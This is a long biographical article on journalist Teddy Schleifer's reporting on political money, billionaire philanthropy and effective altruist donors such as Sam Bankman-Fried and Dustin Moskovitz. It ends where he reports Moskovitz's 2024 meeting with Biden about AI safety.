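# Teddy Schleifer: a reporter's career covering billionaires, political money and AI funding

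## From Princeton to Recode: education and early reporting, 2014 to 2021

Theodore (Teddy) Schleifer is an American journalist who covers how very rich people, especially in Silicon Valley, use their money to gain political and philanthropic influence. He joined the New York Times in June 2024 after working at the Houston Chronicle, CNN, the technology news site Recode and the news company Puck. People who follow AI policy come across his work because some of the wealthy people he covers now direct their money according to their views on AI. He has written about donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and includes many people whose top priority is preventing an AI catastrophe. At the Times he has covered the political committees that fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections.

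Much of what is public about Schleifer's early career comes from two hiring announcements, whose writers had good reason to praise him. Recode's editor in chief, Dan Frommer, wrote the first in May 2017, and the Times's political editor, David Halbfinger, wrote the second in May 2024. The trade site Talking Biz News printed both, in Roush's *Recode hires Schleifer as senior editor* (2017) and Roush's *NY Times hires Schleifer to cover politics and money* (2024).

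### Princeton, the Times and Houston

Schleifer comes from Delaware and graduated from Princeton, according to Frommer. In the summer of 2014 he worked in the Times's Washington bureau as a David Rosenbaum reporting fellow, under Carolyn Ryan and Elisabeth Bumiller. According to Halbfinger's account ten years later, Bumiller advised Schleifer to leave, learn the craft elsewhere in the country and then come back. He went to the Houston Chronicle.

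Houston was also the home of Ted Cruz, then a first-term Republican senator. In March 2015 Schleifer reported in the Chronicle that Cruz would announce a run for president that Monday, the first major candidate of either party to do so. Cruz's senior advisers, speaking anonymously, told the paper that he would skip the usual exploratory committee and declare outright. Frommer and Halbfinger both credit Schleifer with breaking this news, and coverage from the time supports them. In *Ted Cruz Running For President*, Saenz (2015) credited the Chronicle with the first report, even though ABC News had its own confirmation from Cruz's aides. *Ted Cruz to announce his candidacy Monday* (2015), published by the conservative opinion site American Thinker, named Schleifer as the reporter.

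Schleifer was already covering political money. Cruz's advisers told him that they hoped to raise $40 million to $50 million for the primaries. The Texas Tribune's *The Brief* (2015) compared that goal with the $75 million that other Republican strategists thought a candidate would need to get through the first three contests. Hal Lambert, a Cruz fundraiser, replied that a good grass-roots operation could make up for having less money. Within a year, Schleifer was writing about an outside group that Lambert was helping to run and that spent millions on Cruz's behalf.

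### CNN and the Cruz donors

Schleifer had moved to CNN by 8 August 2015, the date of one of his CNN reports in *Organization*, a list of the people working to elect Cruz. He covered the campaign and the large donors around it. Those donors mattered because a super PAC may take contributions of any size from people, companies and unions and spend them on elections. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, according to *Registering as a Super PAC*, published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign-finance law. One person could give Cruz's own campaign at most $5,400 across the primary and the general election, but could give a super PAC $10 million.

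In November 2015 Schleifer reported for CNN that money raised to support Ted Cruz was sitting idle. Keep the Promise, a set of four pro-Cruz super PACs, had collected more than $38 million, nearly all of it from three families. Robert Mercer, a hedge fund magnate, had given $11 million, and the fracking billionaires Dan and Farris Wilks had given $15 million. The Texas Tribune (2016) later wrote that these sums had immediately made them and Toby Neugebauer, a Houston energy investor, the top super PAC donors of the 2016 cycle. Neugebauer's group was supposed to buy the television time. It had planned to run 9,600 minute-long biographical spots in South Carolina but dropped the idea, and it did not expect to be on air before March or April.

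Sources gave Schleifer conflicting reasons for the dropped ad spots. A leader of the super PACs, speaking anonymously, said a nonprofit allied with Marco Rubio, one of Cruz's rivals, had bought time and driven up prices. Others said the lawyers were worried. The Cruz campaign had put hours of raw footage on an obscure YouTube account, and super PAC ads that used it so soon afterwards might look like coordination. Schleifer checked advertising records and found that the first explanation did not fit, because the spots the Rubio group reserved at about that time were to run in early 2016, not that autumn. A sales manager at one South Carolina station also disputed that prices had jumped much. Schleifer left the question unresolved, which seems right on that evidence.

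The later FEC figures confirmed the main point. Sunlight Foundation's *The super PACs behind Ted Cruz’s fundraising juggernaut* (2016) reported that the group had spent $704,182 of its $10 million by February, none of it on independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement.

Schleifer wrote in the CNN story that campaigns and super PACs comb each other's statements in the press for what they cannot legally say to each other in private. Reporters who cover political money therefore sometimes pass messages between the two, and an anonymous super PAC source may be talking to the campaign as much as to the public.

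### What a filing shows and what it hides

Super PACs must report to the FEC who gave them money and how they spent it. Schleifer examined one such filing in CNN's *Who’s funding this pro-Ted Cruz super PAC?* (2016). Stand for Truth, the super PAC that Lambert had helped to start, had raised nearly $2.5 million in the last weeks of 2015. A Dallas couple, Adam and Tara Ross, gave $1 million under their own names, but more than half of the 29 contributions could not be traced directly to a person. On 21 December, five limited liability companies (LLCs) gave $50,000 each, under names such as LL Peoria and LL Fort Wayne. An LLC is easy to register and can have a single owner, so the filing gives the company's name, the date and the amount, but may not show whose money it was. Schleifer wrote that there was no evidence of a coordinated attempt to avoid disclosure.

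Reporters at another outlet, HuffPost, found that the five companies shared an Illinois address with a nursing-home chain and had close links to the chain's chief executive, a known Cruz supporter. Stand for Truth had also misspelled one company's name on its form, writing PF Fort Myers instead of PH Fort Myers, which would have made the company harder to find in corporate records.

The Intercept (2016) traced another donor to Stand for Truth, Children of Israel LLC, which gave the group $400,000 in 2016, by comparing versions of a Republican National Committee filing. The first version listed a $334,000 gift from Saul Fox, a private equity executive, at the home address of the LLC's registered agent. A later version listed the same gift as coming from the LLC, with a memo line that attributed all of it to Fox. Federal rules require an LLC that pays tax as a partnership to tell the recipient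 who is behind it, and the recipient must then report the name. The RNC had eventually done so but Stand for Truth had not, although its treasurer said its filings complied with the rules. The FEC took more than four years over similar complaints from the 2012 election and then deadlocked.

A 501(c)(4) group hides donors more reliably. This type of nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, legally exists to promote social welfare. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that it may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. It reports its substantial donors to the tax authorities, but their identities generally stay private, so people often call its political spending dark money. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* describes how a donor can give to the nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC, which truthfully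 lists the nonprofit as its donor. Freedom Frontier, a 501(c)(4) group in Dallas, gave $2,575,000 to conservative super PACs in the 2016 cycle, and The Intercept, which had unmasked Fox, could not find out who had supplied the money. The sums have since grown. Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’* (2026) put the untraceable money that reached federal committees between December 2024 and December 2025 at about $280 million.

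By the end of his time at CNN, Schleifer was leading its digital coverage of money in politics, according to Halbfinger. Frommer said that Politico had named Schleifer one of the "breakout media stars" of the 2016 election. The CNN stories Frommer picked out included one on why money had mattered less in the presidential race than people expected.

### Recode

Recode, a technology news site owned by Vox Media, hired Schleifer as a senior editor in San Francisco. Frommer announced on 30 May 2017 that Schleifer would "aggressively" follow the money in Silicon Valley. He listed mostly business topics, including big investments, fast-rising startups, and executives and their power struggles. He did not mention elections or charity, unless he meant to include them under "side hustles and ambitious hobbies".

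Seven years later, Halbfinger described the same job quite differently, saying Schleifer had "pioneered" a beat on billionaires such as Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg, covering their political ambitions, their often self-interested philanthropy and their rise as celebrities. The claim that he pioneered the beat comes from an employer and is hard to test, but the change in his subject is easier to see. People who had made fortunes from technology companies were giving large amounts of it away, much of it to politics after Donald Trump's election, and Schleifer had spent two years learning to read the filings.

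### Mind the Gap

His best-documented investigation at Recode appeared on 6 January 2020, under the headline "Inside the secretive Silicon Valley group that has funneled over $20 million to Democrats". The group, Mind the Gap, was a network less than two years old. Barbara Fried, a Stanford law professor, led it with Paul Brest, an emeritus professor of law there, and Graham Gottlieb, a Stanford research affiliate who had held junior posts in Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and White House. Fried is the mother of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose political giving Schleifer later covered at Puck. According to InsideHook's summary of the report, the group's backers included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Ron Conway.

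Mind the Gap told donors where to send their money but did not hold it, as Capital Research Center's *Stealthy PAC Aims to Close the Gaps in Democratic Influence* points out. It based its advice on the effect of the next dollar, an idea familiar to investors. The seats that Democrats were most likely to win from Republicans already attracted plenty of money, so another dollar there would change little. Mind the Gap used statistical models to look for races slightly less likely to flip, where the candidate was short of funds and extra money had a better chance of deciding the result. One donor called it the "Moneyball of politics", after the book about a baseball team that used data to find undervalued players.

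In about three months of the 2018 campaign, the network signed up more than 800 donors. They gave $11 million to candidates in 20 House races and $9 million to organisations that work to get voters to the polls, according to a leaked memo reported in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-connected fundraising group wants to raise $140 million for Democrats in 2020* (2020). The House money averaged $550,000 a race, and some challengers received as much as $640,000. A donor could still give a candidate no more than $5,400 for the primary and general election combined, so raising $640,000 took at least 119 people, which made a shared list useful.

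Ten of the 20 candidates won. The memo credited the network with three more seats than the analytics firm Civis had predicted, and Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that plausible. But the evidence is thin, because 2018 was a strong year for Democrats generally and three seats could easily be a forecasting error.

Mind the Gap had stayed out of sight on purpose, because Republicans watch where Democratic donors send money and then raise funds to match it. The network had no website or social media accounts, and its leaders left it out of their professional biographies. Its structure also helped hide it. Stand for Truth's filing had listed gifts but concealed some of the givers, whereas candidates' filings could correctly list every large donor from Mind the Gap without showing that one group had sent them all. Schleifer could not have found the names of Fried and Brest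 through FEC filings alone, so he needed people and documents from inside the network.

Later that week, Recode published Schleifer's *How Silicon Valley’s secretive donor group plans to beat Trump* (2020), which drew on memos to donors. The memos set out a plan to spend as much as $140 million: up to $100 million on registering voters, about $30 million on turnout and about $10 million on neglected races, mostly in state legislatures. Mind the Gap had already raised at least $35 million for the registration work. Its leaders had told Recode there was no minimum contribution, but one memo listed a "minimum suggested contribution" of $40,000. The network projected that fully funded registration drives would add about 3 million people to the rolls and 750,000 net votes in competitive states.

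Nearly all of the gifts to the registration groups were tax-deductible because they legally counted as philanthropy, even though a Democratic network was directing them for their effect on an election. Schleifer presented this as a use of campaign-finance law with little public disclosure. The blurb for a radio interview with him, *Secret Silicon Valley group spends big money to help Democrats* (Brand, 2020), went further and described the donors as finding a way to "skirt" the law, which his report had not shown. Fried told The Stanford Daily that the group gave free advice to people who wanted to make a difference but were unsure where their money would have an impact.

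The memo had warned donors that publicity would make the network a target. On 7 January, one day after Schleifer's report appeared, the NRCC, the Republican committee for House races, published *Secret Silicon Valley group propping up Torres Small* (2020), which used the report against Xochitl Torres Small, a New Mexico Democrat whom the network had backed.

Some of his other work from that year was closer to ordinary campaign reporting. In August 2020, when Joe Biden chose Kamala Harris as his running mate, Schleifer quoted Cooper Teboe, a Democratic fundraiser in Silicon Valley, who said that about a third of the major West Coast donors he had spoken to were waiting for the choice before deciding whether to give. Kevin Drum (2020), writing in Mother Jones, took this as a sign that Silicon Valley people were surprisingly ignorant of politics, though one fundraiser's estimate is probably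 not a basis for judging a whole industry. Schleifer left Recode in 2021 to become a founding partner of Puck.

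## The billionaire beat at Puck: what he covers and why

### Puck and its readers

Puck is a subscription news company that covers the people at the top of Hollywood, Silicon Valley, Washington and Wall Street. Its reporters started with email newsletters before the website launched in September 2021. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) named Schleifer among the founding partners, along with Dylan Byers from NBC News and Matthew Belloni, a former editor of the Hollywood Reporter. In a launch essay for Puck (2021), Schleifer wrote that the four places were "one big club". He used the investor Marc Andreessen as an example in a May 2022 interview with The Almanac, a Bay Area newspaper, saying that Andreessen was friends with Hollywood agents, lobbied members of Congress and pitched companies to Wall Street bankers.

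Each founding partner owned part of the company and earned a bonus based on the subscriptions and advertising they brought in, according to Bloomberg's *A New Media Startup Treats Reporters Like Social Media Influencers*. Readers paid $100 a year for the newsletters and articles, or $250 to also get calls with the writers and invitations to events. Puck had raised about $7 million from the private equity firm TPG and 40 North Media, and would not say how much of the company its writers owned.

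Schleifer's newsletter was called The Stratosphere. In Newcomer's 2022 podcast episode *Keeping Tabs on the Oligarchs (w/Teddy Schleifer)*, he explained the name by saying that wealthy people travel in rarefied air that other people cannot reach, and that some of them have access to heads of state.

*The e mail newsletter for aspiring elite* (Crouch, 2022) summarised a New Yorker profile in which Clare Malone found that Puck had a "fixation on the rich and powerful" and drew its readers from the same group. Crouch named Sheryl Sandberg, the former Facebook executive, as one of those readers. Schleifer had recently written about her donations to the American Civil Liberties Union for abortion rights. His boss used to joke that Puck was for billionaires to read about their friends. Schleifer told the podcast Tech'ed Up in March 2024 that this undersold Puck a little, but Puck itself advertises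 that CEOs, movie moguls and the White House read it.

John Harris of Politico objected to this kind of publication, arguing that journalists after Watergate prized their distance from political and corporate power, whereas newer outlets boast of their closeness to it. He complained that Puck wrote as much about the troubles of CNN's president as about a possible conflict with China. Harris criticised Puck as a company and did not mention Schleifer.

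A host of the Newcomer podcast raised a similar worry with Schleifer while they were discussing MacKenzie Scott, who had given away roughly $10 billion with very few staff. Schleifer thought the press had been too positive about Scott and that her experiment might yet end badly. The host replied that many of Schleifer's sources worked in philanthropy and would not like to hear that a donor could manage without them, so Schleifer might have a "rooting interest". The conversation moved on before Schleifer answered.

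His published work does not look soft on its subjects. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he pressed the spokesman for Yuri Milner, a Russian-born investor, about Milner's silence, and wrote that the Russian oligarch Alisher Usmanov had supplied early capital for Milner's firm. The firm told him it had taken no Russian money since 2012. The Times hiring memo that Roush reprinted credits Schleifer with reporting that Jack Dorsey had clashed with the board of his company Block over his support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But the host had a subtler worry, that a reporter who is tough on individual billionaires can still pick up a view of how billionaires ought to give from the professionals who advise them.

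### What the beat covers

Schleifer told Hartmann (2021), in an interview for Philanthropy Daily, that while at CNN he noticed reporters in Washington covered money in politics but few looked closely at donors in Silicon Valley. In San Francisco he found plenty of reporters covering technology companies and the venture capital firms that fund them. He wanted to know what happens after someone makes the money: who manages it, how the owner thinks about taxes, what the owner feels obliged to do with it, and what other people lose as a result.

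On the billionaire beat, Schleifer starts with a rich person and follows the money wherever it goes, including to recipients that file nothing with the FEC. A campaign-finance reporter usually starts with a candidate or committee and works back to the donors, as Schleifer did with the Cruz super PACs. A business reporter follows the company and may lose interest in the founder after it is sold.

He describes this as reporting on inequality from the top. On Tech'ed Up, he said that other journalists cover poverty and the social services poor people depend on, while he covers the very rich and the "social services" that surround them, such as tax accountants, wealth managers and family offices, which are private firms that manage one family's fortune. The Times memo quotes him as "focusing on the one-ten-thousandth of one percent" who increasingly shape American life. That is one American in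 a million, or about 340 people. He had given The Almanac a figure of 0.001 percent, ten times as many. Both figures are loose, but they describe a very small group.

Political donations are the easiest route of influence to follow because the law requires public reports of many of them, but they have become harder to trace. In Carnegie Council's *Is Elon Musk the Future of U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2022), Schleifer said that the 501(c)(4) groups that fund super PACs increasingly get money from charities, which do not disclose their donors either. He called reading the public filings increasingly "meaningless". That is too strong, since filings still name many large donors, but his view explains why he relies so much on people who know the donors.

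Philanthropy can matter more than politics to the people it reaches. As an example, Schleifer said on the Newcomer podcast that if Google co-founder Sergey Brin funds research on Alzheimer's instead of Parkinson's or cancer, that choice could affect which patients live. The boundary between charity and business is also vague in Silicon Valley. Schleifer told Hartmann that rich people there care less than those on the East Coast about putting their names on buildings, and often invest in startups with a social purpose and call that giving back, though he was not sure it always was.

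The beat includes taxes because billionaires keep control of the money they don't pay in tax, and because some of them try to change the tax rules. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, promoted Opportunity Zones, a tax break for investing in poorer areas.

The last route, speaking publicly, need not cost anything. In October 2022 Elon Musk tweeted an outline of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, replied. Schleifer recalled that a Princeton committee he sat on in 2014 had decided against Musk as commencement speaker because too few students would know who he was. By 2022 Musk had about 100 million Twitter followers.

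In March 2024 Schleifer said he was very sceptical that Musk would ever get involved in formal political giving. He expected Musk to go on using his voice and not his money. Within about eleven weeks he had corrected that view through his own reporting. By 22 May, when the Times announced his hiring, he had reported that Musk and the investor David Sacks were looking for ways to support Trump. Musk ended up as the largest donor of that election.

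### Donor advisers and impulsive gifts

At Puck, Schleifer often wrote about donor advisers, the people rich donors pay to guide their giving. He admitted on Tech'ed Up that this was not the juiciest material. He covered it because a donor who employs full-time political staff will probably spend more than $10 million in an election cycle. A new hire can be a sign of future gifts months before they appear in a filing.

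Whether a donor had advisers also helped Schleifer tell donors who act from those who mostly talk. Sacks was so prominent on Twitter that Schleifer could not decide whether the press covered him too much or too little. But Sacks had full-time help with his donations, and Schleifer thought he had more influence than his wealth alone would explain. Scott McNealy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave large sums and supported Trump, yet hardly anyone discussed him. Schleifer also looked at whether a donor still ran a company. Employees protest their chief executive's politics, so the most active donors tend to be people who no longer have a large workforce to answer to, such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

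Schleifer said he was always struck by "the lack of process that surrounds gifts". A donor may see a senator's advertisement and decide to give a million dollars, or may give because a friend applies pressure. His host, Niki Christoff, who had advised Eric Schmidt and other billionaires on their giving, said it was worse than that. She described someone cornering a donor at a cocktail party and the donor sort of agreeing to do something.

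These two observations are compatible, even though a donor with full-time staff would be expected to have a process. The staff are evidence of how much the donor intends to spend, but they may have little control over a particular cheque. One person's donations can therefore look like a strategy in campaign filings even when some of them were prompted by a dinner or a friend's phone call.

### Is "billionaire influence" a neutral phrase?

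Schleifer told The Almanac that he does not use "billionaire influence" as a criticism, because it is a fact that these people have a lot of power. He made the same point to Hartmann about the word "billionaire", which he compared to saying that he has hazel eyes, although people on the left and the right use it as an insult. The comparison works for "billionaire", which anyone can check against an estimate of net worth, but to say that a donor influenced an election, a reporter has to judge what would have happened without the money.

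In the Carnegie Council interview, Schleifer himself raised the objection that, in a democracy, founding a successful company does not entitle anyone to decide climate policy or choose the next senator from Wisconsin. The usual example is Newark, New Jersey, where Mark Zuckerberg gave $100 million to reshape the public schools. Critics asked why a man in Silicon Valley should decide whether Newark's teachers got merit pay, and many people regard the project as a failure.

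Schleifer answered that democracy need not be the final test of everything, and that people might prefer to have a billionaire's help even when nobody voted for it, as with the Gates Foundation's work on COVID-19. This argument is reasonable, but it takes a side. He also said that billionaires are not going away soon, so debates about whether Zuckerberg should have $100 billion can feel "ponderous". That answer is weaker, because voters can change the tax laws that affect how large a fortune can grow, and Schleifer himself told The Almanac that reporting like his would inform the debate over a wealth tax. He was less detached in 2021, when he told Hartmann that the growing concentration of power might allow quicker responses to national problems but "borders on oligarchy or something like it".

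Schleifer says reporters should "unearth the facts and let the arguments fall where they may". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Teddy, he called his main ideology "pro-transparency". Facts about billionaires are scarce. The Carnegie Council hosts discussed a YouGov survey in which large numbers of Americans had no view of Larry Ellison, the Oracle co-founder, or of MacKenzie Scott. Schleifer said that donors welcome scrutiny until he applies it, and that publicists at philanthropies had complained when he did ordinary reporting, such as calling former employees.

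A reporter still has to choose which facts to look for. Philanthropisms' *Teddy Schleifer* (2022), another podcast episode, included a question about how he balances stories about individual philanthropists against problems with philanthropy as a whole. He said in The Almanac that personalities matter because they often determine what gets funded, which partly answers the question. That is a good reason to write about Zuckerberg's character when he is paying for schools, but personality explains less about why the law lets private donors have so much say over public schools.

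Leaving the judgment to the public also had a practical problem, because most of the public could not read him. His work at Puck was aimed at insiders and sat behind a paywall that cost at least $100 a year. Some of it reached other people through interviews and outlets that repeated his scoops, but the paywall still weakens his claim that it was public service journalism.

### How much power do billionaires have?

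Schleifer told The Almanac that his coverage probably overstates the power of billionaires and understates that of the wider wealthy class. He said the 1 percent may have more power than people think, and the 0.01 percent less. Someone with $20 million or $30 million can give $50,000 to a state legislative candidate, barely notice the cost and perhaps decide the race. Bay Area millionaires who buy houses with cash have pushed up property prices on the Peninsula, and their spending helps explain why a sandwich there costs $15.

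On the Newcomer podcast, Schleifer pointed out that Michael Bloomberg had spent a billion dollars running for president and had almost nothing to show for it. He thought billionaires' political power had probably peaked in the mid-2010s, before small donations grew, and that it was now greatest in minor races where a candidate might have no other money. He also doubted the popular idea that the investor Peter Thiel was taking over the Republican Party. Two of Thiel's associates, Blake Masters and JD Vance, happened to be running for the Senate in the same year, and Schleifer didn't think that giving $10 million to each man's super PAC had made Thiel a kingmaker.

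Some of this has aged badly. Masters lost, but Vance won and became vice president in 2025, and Musk's spending in 2024 makes it hard to believe that the peak came a decade earlier. One of the Carnegie Council hosts cited a New York Times figure that the top 0.01 percent, the group whose power Schleifer thought people exaggerated, supply 40 percent of political donations. That also counts against him. He replied that the figure could cover only disclosed giving. But Bloomberg's campaign showed that a large share of donations does not guarantee a large share of power, so Schleifer may still be right about many races. He is probably also right that the merely rich get too little attention, though a beat defined by the top few hundred people is not well placed to fix that.

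### What tech donors want

In the same Almanac interview, Schleifer said tech donors cared more about education, immigration and the climate than about tech issues, unless they were running a company the size of Zuckerberg's. He called the opposite view a caricature. It was often unclear which policy would help them. A venture capitalist who backs startups, for example, might benefit if the government broke up the largest technology companies, because they compete with startups.

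He was generalising from the people he covered and gave no figures, but he gave the Carnegie Council a similar list that October, adding foreign aid such as cash transfers and malaria nets. His list was a fair correction to the idea that every tech donor gives money to influence policy for their own benefit, though a donor can sincerely care about climate change and also donate to get friendlier regulation. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was already pushing for cryptocurrency rules that would help his business.

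Two years later Schleifer described the donors differently. Many tech leaders had moved to the right over diversity programmes, transgender issues and the state of San Francisco, and crypto investors were donating to get lighter regulation. He saw no grand plot in this. On Tech'ed Up, he compared it to the refrigerator industry donating to politicians who favour refrigerators and expecting a return on the investment. By the 2026 midterms, tech investors and executives were also funding super PACs to influence how the government regulates AI.

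## Effective altruist donors: how AI risk entered his reporting

Several years before those super PACs existed, Schleifer had come across two donors whose views on AI influenced their giving. Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, both from the effective altruism movement, gave heavily to Democrats and worried that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Why effective altruists pay for work on AI

Effective altruists compare causes by how much good the next dollar or hour of work would do, and they try to give people in distant countries the same weight as people nearby. At first this approach mostly favoured cheap health measures such as malaria nets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, estimates that its recommended charities save a life for several thousand dollars.

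Some donors then decided that preventing a global catastrophe could save lives for even less money. If $100 million of research lowered the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives on average. That is $1,250 per life, less than the cost of saving one with nets. These donors counted AI among the possible causes of such a catastrophe, alongside nuclear war and pandemics, because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves or use them to build weapons.

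The calculation depends on the one-in-100,000 figure, which nobody can measure. If the research is a tenth as effective, saving a life that way costs $12,500, and bed nets save lives for less. Many effective altruists reply that the calculation leaves out future generations, and that counting them makes even a tiny reduction in risk worth paying for. Critics distrust that reply because a guessed probability, multiplied by enough future people, can outweigh the proven results of any charity.

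A few donors paid for much of the work on AI risk. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who spent a year at the US AI Safety Institute, said in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that the small AI safety organisations around Berkeley tend to have some tie to effective altruism or to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the money for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Ben Buchanan, who ran one of CSET's projects, then joined the Biden administration. A reporter who covered Moskovitz's donations could therefore end up reporting on AI policy without planning to.

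### Bankman-Fried before the collapse

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became the best-known example of "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by getting rich and donating the money. Schleifer interviewed him at Recode for *How a crypto billionaire decided to become one of Biden’s biggest donors* (2021), then profiled him for Puck in *The notorious S.B.F.* (16 February 2022), which presented the 29-year-old as typical of a new generation of political mega-donors. By that November, Bankman-Fried had given $39.8 million in the 2022 election cycle, and Fortune (2022) reported that only George Soros had given the Democrats more.

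The political cause Bankman-Fried cared about most in 2022 was preventing pandemics. That May, Schleifer talked to him about Carrick Flynn, an unknown Democrat running for a House seat in Oregon, for a story that Election Law Blog excerpted at length. Bankman-Fried had never met Flynn but was spending about $12 million to elect him, which Schleifer called the most any outside group had ever spent on a single House primary. The money went through Protect Our Future, a super PAC Bankman-Fried had started in February with $9 million.

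The super PAC was a fallback for Bankman-Fried and his brother Gabe, who had lobbied Congress for $30 billion to prepare for future pandemics. When the bill they were counting on included far less, they turned to a California ballot initiative, to which Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million, and to a few candidates who would put pandemics above everything else. Bankman-Fried told Schleifer that no lobby opposed pandemic preparedness and that "the default for everything is inaction". Flynn lost, but if Bankman-Fried was right, one committed member of Congress might have made a difference.

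AI had a larger place in Bankman-Fried's charitable giving. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that year, he discussed giving away $100 million to reduce the risks from AI and pandemics. So the Flynn story showed Schleifer's readers how fear of a catastrophe can lead an effective altruist to fund a campaign, even though the catastrophe in that case wasn't AI.

### After FTX failed

FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders short by more than $11 billion. Schleifer posted a link to his first story about the consequences on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He called himself an "EA-sympathetic journalist" and offered anonymity to anyone who wanted to talk. One reader reminded the others that the Centre for Effective Altruism had published advice on dealing with journalists. Another vouched for him and called the story balanced and accurate.

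Over the next few weeks he described an influence operation much larger than the public filings had shown. On 23 November he reported that Bankman-Fried might have spent as much as $1 billion in the 2024 cycle. He also reported that Bankman-Fried had filed in April to set up a Delaware umbrella organisation, the Center for the Future, to begin a 50-year campaign to change American politics. The Michigan Star, a conservative site, summarised the story. A corporate database supports the report of the Delaware filing, but the claims about larger plans rest on the accounts of people who had spoken to Bankman-Fried, who often talked in very large numbers.

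Schleifer's best-supported exclusive was that Bankman-Fried had given $10 million to One Nation, a nonprofit allied with Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. In *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters*, the watchdog group CREW credits him with being the first to report both the gift and a private dinner that McConnell held with Bankman-Fried and Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, within weeks of it. One Nation does not have to name its donors, but prosecutors later produced evidence of a $10 million wire transfer in August 2022, and a tax document that CREW obtained lists a contribution of the same amount.

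Bankman-Fried had by then claimed that he gave equally to both parties but hid his Republican gifts. Schleifer did not believe him. In a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s McConnell Money Tickle* (2022), he wrote that an adviser to Bankman-Fried had called the claim flatly untrue, though aides had moved "major money" to Republican groups late in the campaign. The same passage mistakenly places the $40 million for Democrats in the 2020 cycle instead of 2022. The trial evidence included a spreadsheet of gifts, which CREW considered confirmation that Bankman-Fried was a major dark money donor. The spreadsheet also showed large gifts to a Democratic nonprofit, so it does not settle whether the two parties got equal amounts, and Schleifer's doubt still looks reasonable.

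### What the courts found

In February 2023 prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of giving tens of millions of dollars through straw donors, who put their names to contributions that someone else pays for. Colleagues may legally coordinate which candidates they support, as long as each gives their own money. Puck, summarizing Schleifer's article on the indictment, wrote that prosecutors had "correctly" ignored the coordination and gone after a more brazen fraud. Schleifer then wrote an article portraying Salame and Nishad Singh, FTX's engineering chief, as both players and pawns in the operation.

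Singh pleaded guilty to campaign-finance charges that month. Salame later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and to running an unlicensed money-transfer business, and received 90 months in prison. He and his co-conspirators made more than 300 unlawful contributions, according to *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

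Bankman-Fried was never tried on a campaign-finance charge. Prosecutors dropped it in July 2023 because of a problem with the extradition treaty between the United States and the Bahamas (The Block, *Prosecutors drop Bankman-Fried campaign finance charge over treaty*, 2023). They instead used the donations as evidence of fraud, to show where customers' money had gone. A jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years. In June 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction and wrote that he had spent customer funds on political contributions, among other things (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026).

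Another Puck report linked FTX to George Santos, the New York Republican whose invented life story became a national scandal. Schwartz (2023), in *How George Santos and Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX are connected by campaign contributions*, credited Puck with revealing a donor swap between Santos and Michelle Bond, a crypto lobbyist and Salame's girlfriend, who was also running for Congress. Each campaign encouraged its supporters to give the maximum to the other candidate. FEC records show that Salame's father gave the maximum to both, which fits that account. Prosecutors charged Bond in 2024 in a separate matter, accusing her of plotting with Salame, now her husband, to take illegal campaign money from FTX. Law360's *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial* reports that a judge has moved her trial to the spring.

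### Three motives at once

On Tech'ed Up in March 2024, Schleifer said that he had been closer to the Bankman-Fried story than to any other for a couple of years, and that it was messy because several explanations were true at once. Bankman-Fried was a crypto entrepreneur pushing for rules that would help his business, a Democrat who loved the political game and its schemes, and an effective altruist who believed in the cause.

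Independent evidence supports the business motive. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, that he was probably spending more than half his time on regulation and going to Washington every couple of weeks. The Flynn campaign is harder to explain as business, because a crypto exchange gains little from pandemic preparedness, although it might gain from a grateful member of Congress.

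Schleifer doesn't rank the motives he lists or say whether the altruism also served as cover for the business. In an interview after the collapse, he asked Bankman-Fried how far his image and donations had protected him. Bankman-Fried replied that a lot of corporate social responsibility was just branding, and that effective altruism was separate. His answer is weak evidence, since the judge who sentenced him said he had repeatedly lied under oath. Schleifer's account is still more convincing than calling Bankman-Fried purely a believer or purely a fraud, because it can explain both the $12 million for Flynn and the dinner with McConnell.

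### Moskovitz meets Biden

Schleifer had covered Moskovitz since his time at Recode, when he told the podcast The Ethical Rainmaker that Moskovitz was "probably the most prominent billionaire philanthropist in effective altruism". In 2024, Schleifer wrote a long article about Moskovitz for Puck and posted its opening paragraphs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who knew Moskovitz were likely to see them.

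The article opens at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco in February 2024, when Moskovitz met President Biden for the first time. Schleifer reported that the meeting's stated purpose, previously undisclosed, was to discuss AI safety, which had consumed Moskovitz for a year or two, but Schleifer thought the real subject was money. Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million to elect Biden in 2020, and Biden needed donors again.

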